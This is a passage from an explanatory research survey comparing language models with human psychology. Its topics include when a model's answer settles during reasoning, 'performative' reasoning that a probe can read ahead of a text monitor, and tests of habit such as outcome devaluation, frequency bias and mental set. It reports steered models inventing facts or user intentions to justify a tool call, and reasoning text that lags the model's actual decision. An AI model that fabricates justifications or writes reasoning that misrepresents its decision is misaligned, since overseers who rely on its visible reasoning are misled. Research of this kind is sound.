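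A step-removal test deletes one sentence from a model's written reasoning and has the model answer the question again, given the remaining sentences. Basu and Chakraborty define "necessity" as the share of sentences whose removal changes the answer. They also show the model each sentence alone, and define "sufficiency" as the share that recovers the original answer.

### When an answer counts as settled

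A model's preference can waver, so researchers need a rule for deciding when it has settled. In *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) give a precise rule for questions with a fixed set of answers. For a yes-or-no question, they calculate at each token the probabilities that the model would continue with a phrase meaning yes and with one meaning no. They define δ as the logarithm of the first probability minus the logarithm of the second, so δ is positive when the model favours yes. If we consider only these two answers, the probability of yes is 1/(1 + e^−δ), so a δ of 2 corresponds to about 0.88.

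The answer onset is the first token at which a program can read the answer from the text. The commitment time is the earliest token before the onset at which the model favours its eventual answer, δ has a magnitude of at least 2, and the preference does not switch again before the onset. The lead is the number of tokens from commitment to onset.

Suppose a user asks the coding agent whether an edit calls for the full test suite, and "yes" appears at token 40 of its response. The figures here are invented, and for simplicity the table gives δ at every fifth token.

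| Token | δ | Probability of yes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.4 | 0.92 |
| 10 | −0.6 | 0.35 |
| 15 | 1.1 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 2.3 | 0.91 |
| 25 | 1.7 | 0.85 |
| 30 | 3.0 | 0.95 |
| 35 | 3.4 | 0.97 |

δ exceeds 2 at token 5, but the preference has switched to no by token 10. The preference returns to yes at token 15, but δ does not exceed 2. The commitment time is 20, because δ exceeds 2 there and stays positive afterwards, even when it dips at token 25. The lead is 40 − 20 = 20 tokens.

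Zhang and colleagues applied the definition to Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, using deliberately simple questions such as whether the sum of four numbers is even. The model had to write five lines ending in a verdict. The mean lead was 17 to 31 tokens in the main conditions and shorter in a stricter replication. The model's preference also settled early when its answer was wrong. They caution that an early commitment time does not prove that the later text has no effect. Nobody can apply the definition while the model is still writing, because its preference could still change.

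### Reasoning that continues after the answer has settled

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) calls reasoning performative when a model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as if the question were open. The study compared forced answers and probes with a monitor, a separate language model that read the same stretch of reasoning. The monitor either named the answer the text pointed to or replied that the text did not yet show one. Its output is an estimate of what a reader could tell from the words, whereas the probe estimates what the model will answer.

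They tested two large open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, on two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU, which they used in a corrected version, covers 57 subjects and mostly requires recall. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions, which usually take several steps to answer.

To calculate performativity, they plotted each method's accuracy in predicting the final answer as the reasoning progressed, smoothed the curves, and found their slopes in each successive 5% of the reasoning. Performativity is the average difference between the slope for the probe, or for forced answering, and the slope for the monitor.

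| Model and test | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

On MMLU, the probe was highly accurate almost from the start and had little room to improve, while the monitor's accuracy rose as the text came to show what the probe had already detected. On GPQA-Diamond, the probe's and monitor's accuracy rose together for DeepSeek-R1, so the writing seems to have accompanied real progress towards an answer. The contrast between the two benchmarks was much smaller for GPT-OSS. Because the measure is a difference in slopes, 0.417 does not mean that 42% of the reasoning was performative, and a probe that stayed ahead of the monitor by a constant amount would score 0.

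Difficulty matters because a model can answer an easy question without working through it in writing, and what counts as easy depends on the model. Boppana and colleagues also probed smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. On the same MMLU questions, the final answer was harder to predict at the start of the smaller models' reasoning, and the probe's accuracy started near chance for the smallest model, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Written reasoning that is performative in a large model may therefore be necessary in a smaller one.

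Expressions of doubt were also at least partly genuine. In DeepSeek-R1's MMLU answers, backtracking, reconsideration and sudden realisations made up 2.0% of steps when the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90% throughout, and 4.5% otherwise. In one answer about what a line of code prints in Python 3, the model first leaned towards the Python 2 result, then noted the difference between the versions, and the probe's prediction changed at around the same point. Across all the answers, however, Boppana and colleagues found that such remarks did not consistently come before or after changes in the probe's confidence.

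In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) made models answer after each sentence of their reasoning and found that confidence usually jumped at a single sentence, which they call the commitment boundary. It came after 13% to 23% of the reasoning tokens in a Gemma model and after 43% to 68% in the smaller gpt-oss-20b. On competition mathematics problems, altering 20% of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning before the boundary left its answer unchanged in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when the altered numbers came after the boundary.

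Scalena and colleagues concluded that the model family matters more than difficulty, which seems to conflict with *Reasoning Theater*. The difference may arise partly because they excluded every problem the model could answer correctly without reasoning, and one would expect the most performative text on those easy problems.

A reader cannot reliably tell from the wording which sentence is decisive. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) describes a geometry solution with two similar-looking self-checks. One had no effect on the probability of the final answer, while the other uncovered a sign error and raised it from about 52% to 94%.

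### Decisions that a probe can read before any reasoning

An agent often has to decide whether to act at all. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would call a tool, such as a weather service, from activations recorded before its first word of reasoning. The score was how often the probes ranked a random case with a tool call above a random case without one, so chance is 0.5. It was above 0.9 for both small models on both sets of requests. The score dipped early in the reasoning and recovered by the end, and the first predictions agreed with the last more than 80% of the time.

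To test whether this signal influences the decision, the researchers took the model's average activations before a tool call and subtracted the average for cases without one. They then added or subtracted multiples of this difference as the model worked, a method called steering. At the strongest setting, steering reversed the decision in 11% to 79% of cases, depending on the model, the requests and the direction of steering. Steering with a difference taken from an unrelated true-or-false task did not reverse any decisions.

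In one example, a user asked to hear the song "Baby Shark" when the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, the model replied that it could not play music. With steering, its reasoning noted the same mismatch but then concluded that the correct action was to set the volume to 100. Such justifications were common. For one model and set of requests, two AI judges agreed on how to classify the reasoning in 58 cases where steering had produced a tool call. In 53 of those cases, they found that the reasoning had invented facts or user intentions to justify the call.

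These results show that a model can write a fluent justification for an action that something else caused. They are weaker evidence that the model had decided before it began to reason, because Esakkiraja and colleagues kept steering the model while it wrote its reasoning. A probe can also predict the model's action by detecting an obvious feature of the request. For example, if a prompt offers no suitable tool, the prompt alone predicts that the model won't call one.

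Comparing the probe with a classifier that uses only the text helps rule this out. *Why2Speak* (2026) made this comparison for a model that could either act or abstain. For the first three-quarters of the reasoning, the probe scored between 0.64 and 0.68, which was within uncertainty of the text-only score of 0.63. The probe reached 0.976 only at the end, so the model appears to have decided late.

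A probe that seems to read a model's final answer can also be reading only the next word. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several candidate answers and probed it just before it named a wrong candidate. One probe correctly identified the candidate the model was about to name 96.6% of the time. Another, trained to identify the final answer, was right 22.1% of the time, compared with about 19% for guessing. With a different model, test and type of probe, the final answer was easier to read than the next word, so researchers need to check for this confusion in each new setting. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) adds that the answer a probe can read early may not be the one the model would give if stopped there. In its experiments, the answers models gave when stopped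 usually became stably correct only near the end of their reasoning.

### What deleting a step can establish

Basu and Chakraborty tested the visible, step-by-step answers of 16 models by removing steps. When GPT-5.4 judged whether reviews were positive or negative, removing a sentence changed its answer 0.1% of the time, and a single sentence was enough to recover the answer 98% of the time. They call such reasoning decorative if writing it also does little to improve accuracy. Kimi-K2.5, by contrast, solved 2% of a set of school mathematics problems when told to answer directly and 96% when it wrote out steps, yet only 1.4% of those steps were necessary. Basu and Chakraborty call this scaffolding, meaning that the writing helps even though no particular sentence seems to matter.

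Low necessity is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test shows the question again and the model can work out the answer without the missing sentence. Two sentences may also contain the same information, so removing either one changes nothing. Basu and Chakraborty reply that if a model has *k* independent routes to its answer, necessity can be at most 1/*k*, and they infer that GPT-5.4 would need at least 1,000 routes to judge a review. But the inequality sets an upper limit on the number of routes, not a lower one, and two complete routes would be enough to reduce necessity to zero.

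The highest scores are also doubtful. On the reviews, OpenAI's o4-mini had a necessity of 88% and a sufficiency of 1.6%, which Basu and Chakraborty interpret as genuine reasoning. But the task has only two answers and the prompt includes the review, so even random guessing should have recovered the original answer about half the time. A failure to return or extract answers could produce both numbers.

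*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) found that models given a finished chain of thought tend to copy the answer written in it. When the researchers stopped models during their own reasoning, fewer than 5% of the eventually correct answers were available after the first step, and accuracy rose gradually. Removing steps from a finished text that still contains the answer can therefore make those steps look unnecessary, even when the model needed them to reach the answer.

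Comparisons within one model are more informative. Basu and Chakraborty wrote short reviews that contained either a single telling word or conflicting signals, such as terrible acting and a beautiful story. For three models whose reasoning usually looked decorative, necessity was 3% to 18% with a single telling word and 28% to 35% with conflicting signals. Both conditions included the question and the remaining sentences, so the models seem to have relied more on their written steps when the evidence conflicted.

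### Reasoning length and layer depth as measures of effort

People usually give a practised response faster than one they have to work out, so psychologists use response time to measure effort. An AI system's response time also depends on its hardware, so researchers count the tokens in its chain of thought instead.

In *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, Davidson (2026) asked 1,854 people and six reasoning models which of two invented social media posts was more likely to break a hate-speech policy. When both posts contained the same slur, which makes the choice harder, people took about 31% longer than for other pairs, and the models wrote 51% to 306% more reasoning. For single decisions, human response time and reasoning length correlated at only 0.15 to 0.19. The correlation rose to between 0.85 and 0.93 when Davidson averaged over all decisions with the same combination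 of language, since averaging removes much of the variation between people and posts.

Other studies also find a correspondence between human and model effort, though its strength varies. Davidson reports that de Varda and colleagues found correlations of 0.34 to 0.89 across seven kinds of reasoning task. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) found a correlation on tasks that involve choosing between explanations, after controlling for question length. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) found weak correlations of 0.16 to 0.30 in five reasoning models on abstract puzzles.

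Chen, Loca and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudowords as probes*, found no general correspondence between human response times and the length of models' reasoning. One task was to choose which of two made-up, Italian-looking words was closer in meaning to a real word, and the other was to choose which of two real words was closer to a made-up one. They tested DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini under two prompts each, which gave eight correlations across the two tasks. Only one, 0.28 for o4-mini, was statistically reliable, and one such result in eight could easily be luck. With just 50 items per correlation, the study could have missed links as weak as those on the abstract puzzles, but its results do count against a strong correspondence that holds for every kind of task.

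A model's effort can be informative even if the model does not resemble people. To detect a routine, we can check whether the model puts less effort into a familiar-looking problem than into an equally demanding unfamiliar one. Total length is a crude measure of effort because some models write a great deal after settling on an answer. Counting only the tokens before the commitment boundary, the point where the answer settles, would probably come closer to the effort the answer required.

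Effort may also vary within the calculation of a single token. A language model passes each token through a fixed series of layers. The logit lens reads the intermediate activations to estimate which answer the model would give if it stopped at a particular layer. *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes* (Hu, Lepori and Franke, 2025) defines "time to decision" as the layer from which the model consistently prefers the correct answer to a chosen wrong one. For example, when the question is the capital of Illinois, the correct answer is Springfield and the wrong one is Chicago, which is tempting because it is the larger city.

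Across 18 language models, the decision generally came in a later layer when the wrong answer was tempting. In many comparisons, adding layer-based measures to the models' final probabilities also improved predictions of people's accuracy, response times and mouse movements. But if a model never prefers the correct answer, Hu and colleagues assign it the last layer, so a quick, confident mistake is scored as maximum effort. Recording the layer at which the model settles on its final answer, right or wrong, would be better for detecting routines. The differences between layers may be small, since *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) found that the probability of the answer often rises sharply only near the final layers.

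### An easy question or a habit?

Suppose the coding agent has already decided to run the full test suite before it writes any reasoning, spends few tokens on the decision, and would decide the same if any sentence of its reasoning were removed. A habit triggered by saving a file would produce this pattern, but so would a sound judgement that the network can make without writing anything down, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The MMLU results fit the sound-judgement explanation well, because a model that already knows what a historical term means doesn't need to deliberate about it.

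To distinguish a habit from a sound judgement, a researcher can keep the cue and change a fact that should affect the answer. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) describes a case that looks more like a habit. In one open model, superficial features of the task led to an early answer, and the model kept that answer even when its reasoning touched on the decisive premise. The early answer alone could have come from either, but a sound judgement should have responded to the premise.

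For the coding agent, one could prepare pairs of similar-looking comment edits, in which one comment is an ordinary note and the other contains a setting that changes how the tests run. An agent that judges each edit should settle on the full suite more readily for the setting. If its forced answers settle on the full suite equally early and firmly for both, even when it writes in its reasoning that the note cannot affect anything, it is more likely to have a fixed response to saved edits. The project must not contain a written rule to test every change, because that would have the same effect.

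Late commitment does not rule out a learned routine either. A model may have learned to examine the options in every multiple-choice question in order, and its answer may depend on each line it writes. Scalena and colleagues found that when gpt-oss-20b repeated a mathematics problem, it often passed through the same intermediate guesses. The median overlap between the sets of guesses in two attempts was 0.71, where 1 means identical. A learned procedure could cause this overlap, but so could the problem, if most solvers would reach the same partial results.

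## Does the behaviour continue when its outcome no longer matters?

A coding agent that decides to run the full test suite before it has reasoned about the edit may be acting out of habit or sound judgement. Outcome devaluation, which keeps the cue but makes the action's outcome worthless, can help distinguish the two. Psychologists have used it on animals since the early 1980s.

### Devaluation in animals and people

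Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson developed the test with rats. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* (Watson, Gladwin and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual procedure. An animal first learns that pressing a lever brings food. The experimenter then makes the food undesirable, for example by letting the animal eat its fill. Finally, the animal gets the lever back, but pressing it no longer brings food.

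The last stage omits the food to prevent further learning. If the unwanted food still arrived, even a purely habitual animal might gradually stop pressing as it learned that pressing has an unpleasant result. Without food, an animal can press less from the start only by combining two things it already knows, that the lever brings this food and that it no longer wants the food. An immediate drop indicates goal-directed behaviour, while continued pressing suggests that the surroundings trigger the response. In these experiments, animals could adjust at once, but extensive training made their pressing habitual.

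Psychologists have found it much harder to produce habits in people in the laboratory. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, reported five failed attempts. In an earlier experiment by Tricomi and colleagues that had seemed to succeed, people pressed keys to earn two snacks, then ate one until they no longer wanted it. Those with one day of training then pressed less for that snack, while those with three days kept pressing. Three later studies failed to reproduce the difference. In two of them, most people kept pressing after either amount of training, and the researchers concluded that the task creates habits within a day.

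Vázquez-Millán and colleagues suspected that the snack had never fully lost its value. Participants knew nobody would make them eat their winnings during the test. They might have wanted the food for later, thought a high total would count as a good performance, or pressed because they were bored. The team repeated the experiment with money. The 107 students earned pictures of gold bars and diamonds, which were worth the same until the team announced in a message that gold would now reduce their payment. Most students then behaved in a goal-directed way, however long they had trained. Habit-like pressing was more common among those who had misunderstood the message.

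Another standard test, contingency degradation, changes the link between action and outcome, so that pressing the key now prevents the reward. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) found that this test fails to detect habit induction in humans.

These failures may have occurred because people can suppress a practised response if they have time to think. Watson and colleagues gave participants only 600 milliseconds to respond. The participants collected ice creams from passing vans and scooters, whose logos showed which ice cream each one carried. At test, some ice creams that had earned points in training lost them instead. People mistakenly pressed for these more often than for ice creams they should have ignored in training too. The correct response to both was to do nothing, but people had a practised response to suppress only for the first kind. Longer training made the responses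 feel more automatic to participants but did not make them less flexible.

For a language model, the nearest equivalent of time pressure is probably a limit on how much it can reason before it acts. A test that allows unlimited reasoning may miss a routine that would appear under such a limit.

### A simple index

The simplest measure of sensitivity to an outcome is a subtraction:

index = rate of the action when the outcome is valued − rate when it is not

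Suppose the coding agent runs the full suite after 95% of comment edits when a colleague will read the results, and after 30% when nobody will. The index is 65 percentage points, so the outcome matters a great deal. Rates of 95% and 93% would give an index of 2 points and suggest that the outcome hardly matters. Rates of 3% and 2% would also give a low index, 1 point, but for an agent that almost never runs the suite, so researchers should report both rates along with the difference.

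With people, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues also correct for how fast each person pressed before one outcome lost its value. They take the change in pressing for the outcome that kept its value and subtract the change for the one that lost it. If someone goes from 20 presses to 18 for diamonds, which kept their value, and from 20 to 6 for gold, which lost it, the result is −2 − (−14) = 12. Without the correction, a person who had always pressed faster for diamonds could look goal-directed.

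The comparison is easier with an AI system because researchers can copy it. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, recommend comparing identical copies over repeated runs, since a model chooses partly at random and one run shows little. An experimenter could devalue an outcome by setting its reward to zero without notice or by telling the agent that the outcome is now worthless. Telling the agent is closer to the animal test, because an agent that stops only after several unrewarded attempts may have learned from those attempts.

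### A key with no door to open

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on grids drawn in text, where it had to reach a goal square one move at a time. In some grids a locked door blocked the way, and the model needed a key, which it picked up automatically on entering the key's square. It collected the key in every one of these runs. In other grids there was no door, so the key was useless, and the model collected it in 17% of runs. The index is therefore 100 − 17 = 83 points.

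The agent's key-collecting was therefore mostly goal-directed, and even the remaining 17% may not be habitual. Because pickup is automatic, an agent heading straight for the goal will collect any key on its path. One could measure how often this happens by removing the key from the same grids and counting how often the agent still crosses that square. If it did so in 15% of runs, for example, the key's attraction would account for only 2 of the 17 percentage points. The study's main results do not include the crossing rate.

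The researchers also found that 75% of the agent's non-optimal moves in these grids went towards the key. This figure needs a baseline too. On an open grid with the goal to the lower right, the non-optimal moves are up and left. If the key is to the upper left, all of those moves go towards it, even if the agent ignores it. Non-optimal moves were also rare, making up about 3% of all moves.

A third kind of grid had two equally short routes to the goal, one of them with a useless key on it. The agent collected the key in 67.3% of runs, about 17 percentage points above the 50% expected from an agent with no preference between the routes. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large over some 100 runs. But the agent may have favoured that route even without the key, for example because it prefers to go right before it goes down. The researchers also ran the agent on matching grids without a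 key, which is the right control, and found that its paths differed considerably between the two versions. However, they did not report how often it took the same route when the key was absent.

Even a real preference for the key would be weak evidence of a habit here, because taking that route required no extra moves. The runs without a door are more informative, since a detour to the key wastes moves, but the agent may not have registered that the door was missing.

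The other half of the study used probes to examine what the agent represented. From activations recorded before the agent reasoned, a probe identified the contents of about 70% of squares. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the map reconstructed from the probe's output, so many apparent lapses may have come from an inaccurate representation of the grid. It is less clear that the agent used this map. The researchers replaced activations with those from a grid where the agent or goal was elsewhere, but this changed the agent's moves only when they did it at every layer at once. The maps also had no category for keys, so they cannot show whether the agent knew that the key was useless.

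### Past reward or a model of the task

Devaluation tests what happens after one large change, whereas the two-step task tests for signs of habit over a long series of ordinary choices. On each trial, a person chooses between two options, A and B. Option A usually leads to one place, X, and occasionally to another, Y, while B usually leads to Y and occasionally to X. The probability of a reward at each place drifts over time, so the person has to keep learning.

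Suppose someone chooses A, lands unexpectedly in Y and receives a reward. A person who simply repeats whatever was last rewarded will choose A again. A person who uses a model of the task will see that Y is now a good place to be and that B is the usual way there, and will switch to B. The strategies differ only after these rare transitions:

| Previous trial | Choice based on past reward | Choice based on a model of the task |
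|---|---|---|
| Usual transition, reward | Repeat | Repeat |
| Usual transition, no reward | Switch | Switch |
| Rare transition, reward | Repeat | Switch |
| Rare transition, no reward | Switch | Repeat |

Researchers call these strategies model-free and model-based. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) explains that a model-free learner adjusts slowly because it stores a single value for each action and moves that value a little towards each new reward. In the simplest case, each update adds η × (reward − stored value), where η is the learning rate. If the stored value is 1, η is 0.1 and the reward falls to 0, the stored value is still 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, after ten unrewarded attempts. A model-based learner has a model of the task, so it can change its choice as soon as it learns that the reward has gone.

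A model-free learner differs slightly from a habitual one because it responds to reward, though slowly. People usually show a mixture of both patterns. Anyone who gives the task to a language model also has to disguise it, because the model's training text probably describes the task and its correct strategy.

### Repetition of earlier choices

A system may also repeat an action simply because it has done so before. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Google's Gemma2 models on a task with ten buttons, each with a different average reward that the model has to discover by pressing. The researchers invented histories in which one button appeared up to 100 times in a row, then asked the model for its next choice. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, chose the most frequent button 96% of the time, even when its reward was low, a pattern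 the researchers call frequency bias. The 27-billion-parameter model did so 14% of the time, close to the 10% expected from random choice, but it tended to settle too early on the best button it had tried.

The small model could not have learned to prefer that button in training, because the researchers had made up the history. If it learned a routine, it was to copy whatever the prompt repeats. Schmied and colleagues suspect that the copying comes from training on text, where continuing a pattern is usually a good prediction. Reinforcement learning on the button task halved the small model's bias, from 70% to 35%, when the history contained up to ten repetitions, but the bias remained high after many repetitions.

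The larger model failed differently, by identifying the right button and then often pressing another. The researchers told it to follow a standard rule that adds a bonus to each button's average reward, with a larger bonus for buttons it has tried less often, and then picks the highest total. Its written calculation identified the right button 87% of the time. Even after a correct calculation, it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried 58% of the time and the button it had just identified only 21% of the time. Schmied and colleagues call this the knowing-doing gap. Claude 3.5 Haiku had also described a method it did not use, for addition, but it still got the sum right, whereas Gemma2's results suffered because the method it described was better than the one it used.

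Agents may also be less likely to abandon an approach if they chose it themselves. In *From Inertia to Objectivity*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 245 web searches whose results were clearly irrelevant, so the right next step was to search again. In one condition, the conversation showed the model making the search itself, while the other presented the same results as coming from an outside source. Almost all the models were about 15% to 30% better at rejecting the results when the search was not their own. The researchers call this difference inertia bias.

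A simpler routine could produce the same difference. In records of agents at work, agents usually open a page after a search, and a model may have learned to do the same regardless of who chose the query. One could test this by keeping the format of a search command but attributing it to another agent. If the model still opens a page, the simpler routine is the more likely explanation.

Repetition is also easy to overlook in a model that predicts behaviour well. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) examines Centaur, a language model that other researchers had trained on human choices from 160 experiments. In one task, two options paid off 80% and 20% of the time, and these rates swapped after 50 trials. A formula that mostly repeats the previous choice can predict an adaptable person's choices fairly well, since people rarely switch. But when the formula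 makes its own choices, it never adapts to the swap. Centaur predicted choices better than the ordinary Llama model it was built from, yet in some runs it kept choosing the original option after the swap. Researchers therefore need to let a system make its own choices, because it can predict someone else's accurately and still persist like this.

### When persistence is the right choice

Some persistence is sensible. A key that fails once may only have jammed, so an agent should probably try it again. To measure excessive persistence, a researcher has to know when an ideal agent would give up. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) built a puzzle world in which they could calculate this point exactly.

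In their games a key normally opens a chest 80% of the time. In a small share of games, *ν*, the lock has changed, so the key never works and another tool, such as a hammer, does. After *k* failures, the probability that the lock has changed is

*ν* / (*ν* + (1 − *ν*) × 0.2^*k*)

because a working key fails *k* times in a row with probability 0.2^*k*. On a last attempt, the hammer is the better bet once this probability exceeds 0.44. When *ν* is 5%, an ideal agent therefore tries the key twice before it switches.

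The researchers trained small language models from scratch on 9 million games, then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded only success. The table shows how the models divided their probability between the two tools.

| Share of games with a changed lock | Failures so far | Probability that the lock has changed | Hammer, before reinforcement learning | Hammer, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 21% | 22% | 10% |
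| 5% | 2 | 57% | 56% | 77% |
| 30% | 1 | 68% | 67% | 84% |

Reinforcement learning made the models more likely to keep the key when that was the better bet and more likely to switch when switching was better. The familiar tool wins most games, so training might have taught them to keep it regardless of the odds.

The result depended on whether the models had seen enough timely switches. When the training games showed the hammer in at most 1 of 232 decisions after two failures, none of 90 runs learned to switch. Reinforcement learning cut the small probability these models gave the hammer by a quarter to a half. The algorithm compares several attempts at the same puzzle, and it can strengthen the new action only if at least one attempt uses it and wins. A run had an even chance of learning to switch when about 35 groups of attempts were expected to include such a win. With four to eight times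 as much training, most of the runs tried at the 1-in-232 level learned to switch.

These models are tiny and their environment is artificial, but the mechanism could apply to the coding agent. If the agent almost never skips the tests during training, reinforcement learning can rarely reward skipping them. The reward would also have to favour skipping, for instance by penalising wasted time. If the reward depends only on whether the software works, the routine may remain.

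### Why routines form

Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, propose that habits help a system apply past learning to new situations. Their theory, minimum description length control, starts from a principle in statistics: the best model of some data is the one that gives the shortest total description, counting both the model itself and the ways in which the data depart from it. They apply this to behaviour. An agent has a policy π, which determines the probability of each action in each situation, and a simpler default policy π₀. Training maximises

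E[R] − *λ* × [L(π₀) + L(π|π₀)]

where E[R] is the expected reward, L(π₀) is the complexity of the default, L(π|π₀) is the amount of information needed to specify how the agent's behaviour departs from the default, and *λ* sets how much these costs matter compared with reward.

Suppose a coding agent runs the full test suite after 90% of edits by default, but would do better to run it after only 10% of comment edits. Switching to 10% for those edits would be a departure of 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.9), or about 2.5 bits, from the default. If *λ*, the penalty per bit, is 0.1, the agent should switch only if it gains more than 0.25 units of reward. Avoiding a few seconds of unnecessary testing may gain less than that, in which case the agent keeps the routine. The agent could also make its default distinguish comments from code, but that would make the default more complex.

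Moskovitz and colleagues simulated the theory with two neural networks, one for each policy. In a navigation task with a common destination and a rare one, the default network learned to ignore the instruction that named the destination. The complete agent still reached both, but when the researchers disabled the other network, it always went to the common one. In another simulation, an agent that had trained longer on an action took longer to abandon it once it no longer affected rewards. The default network had absorbed the action by then, so abandoning it meant departing from the default, which carried a larger penalty than changing course early in training.

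This matches the animal results better than the human ones, because longer training has often failed to make people less flexible in laboratory experiments. The simulations also reproduce the general pattern of earlier findings but not their exact size. A language model does not necessarily contain two separate policies.

Language-model training often includes a related penalty. Schmied and colleagues penalised their models for moving away from the original model's probabilities, using the same measure of distance, but the original model stayed fixed as the reference and nothing pushed it to become simpler. When Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues added a strong penalty of this kind, their models needed about one and a half times as many successful groups to learn the switch. Penalising departures from a reference model can therefore slow the loss of an old response, as the theory would predict.

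### Ruling out other reasons to continue

If an action continues after devaluation, researchers still have to show that the system understood the change. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues point out that an average across participants is not enough, because a few high scores can hide participants who did not understand. For the coding agent, a researcher can copy the conversation just before the agent acts and ask the copy who will use the test results, so that the question does not remind the original. Runs in which the copy answers wrongly should not count as evidence of habit. A correct answer helps show that the original understood, but the knowing-doing gap means that a model can write down the relevant fact and still not act on it.

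The outcome must also have affected the behaviour in the first place. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested whether seven language models worked better for outcomes they preferred. Each model wrote the same essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation under two prompts that differed only in what would happen if the work succeeded, such as how many lives it would save in a particular country. Judges compared the two pieces without seeing the promised outcomes. The paper's subtitle calls the result a "utility-behavior gap". If a model's effort never depended on an outcome, making that outcome worthless would not change the effort, and an index of zero would not be evidence of a habit.

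The system must also be able to act otherwise. Schulz and Scheuber distinguish a machine's abilities, which are what it can do when the situation calls for it, from its dispositions, which are what it does when its abilities are intact. Explicitly asking the agent to skip the tests can show whether it is able to stop. If the test suite runs anyway, ordinary code may be launching it rather than the agent.

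Another control checks that the agent responds to the relevant information, not just to a change in the prompt. In *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents*, Jia (2026) removed the decisive information from prompts, scrambled it, or replaced it with information from another case, while keeping the rest of the task similar. In one experiment, two models always chose the prescribed action when they saw the decisive information, but did so at most 21% of the time when they instead saw the surrounding context alone, the usual frequencies of the actions, or scrambled information. The task was easy because the decisive information included the code for the action, but the same controls can be used with harder tasks.

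For the coding agent, the results might look like this, with invented figures from 200 runs per condition:

| Added to the prompt before a comment edit | Runs with the full suite |
|---|---|
| A colleague will use the test results | 96% |
| An unrelated note of the same length | 95% |
| Nobody will use the test results | 91% |
| Nobody will use the test results, so please skip the tests | 2% |

The index is 96 − 91 = 5 points, with a margin of error of about 5 points. The agent can stop when asked, but the value of the results has little effect on what it does. If the copies also answered the question about the results correctly, misunderstanding is an unlikely explanation.

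The agent may still have a reason to continue. A project file may require the tests, or the agent may be checking that it didn't accidentally damage a line of code, just as some participants may have kept earning snacks to eat later. Researchers can remove the written rule and make the precaution interfere with the task, for example by giving the agent too little time to both run the suite and finish. If it then runs the suite after editing a comment and misses the deadline, caution is a poor explanation for the behaviour.

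## Does a familiar pattern take over when the problem has changed?

Researchers can keep the goal the same and, instead of devaluing the outcome, change the problem so that it still looks familiar but needs a different solution. A system that responds mainly to how the problem looks will then use the old method or give the old answer, even though it no longer fits.

### The water-jar experiment

The psychologist Abraham Luchins published the classic test of this kind in 1942. *Overcoming the Mental Set Effect in Programming Problem Solving* (Sergeyuk, Titov and colleagues, 2023) describes its design. Participants worked out how to measure a given amount of water with three jars. In one problem the jars held 21, 127 and 3 litres, and the target was 100 litres. Participants could solve it by filling the largest jar, then pouring off 21 litres once and 3 litres twice (127 − 21 − 2 × 3 = 100).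 The same formula solved all the early problems.

Later problems also had a shorter solution. To get 18 litres from jars of 15, 39 and 3, one can again calculate 39 − 15 − 2 × 3, but adding 15 and 3 is easier. Participants who had practised the formula used it more often than the shortcut, whereas people who start with the later problems usually find the shortcut. Psychologists call this effect of practice a mental set, or the Einstellung effect.

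Both methods give 18 litres, so a researcher who checks only the answers will miss the effect. Some versions therefore add problems on which the formula fails. One in *Mind the Trap* has jars of 14, 39 and 8 and a target of 6. The formula gives 39 − 14 − 2 × 8 = 9, but 14 − 8 gives 6. According to *Using position rather than color at the traffic light*, people who have practised the formula take longer to solve such problems or never solve them. When they think aloud, they keep starting with the wrong jar even while looking for another method.

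Someone who takes the long way may not know a shorter one. Sergeyuk and colleagues guarded against this in a version for programmers. They screened 129 Python developers for those who wrote less efficient code despite having ticked the better function on a list of functions they knew. For example, a developer might add up numbers with a hand-written loop instead of Python's built-in sum function. They found 57 such developers, of whom 39 completed the experiment. Changing the code editor's colours did not get them to switch to the better functions, and neither did adding an instruction to forget their earlier solutions.

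*Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?* (Haq, Chhaya and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test on GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1, all from 2024. Some of the problems were sums with a shortcut, such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 7 + ?, where one can ignore the sevens and add 5 and 9. Sums such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 3 + ? need the full calculation. If a model first solves six of the longer problems, a mental set should make it take more steps on the shortcut problems.

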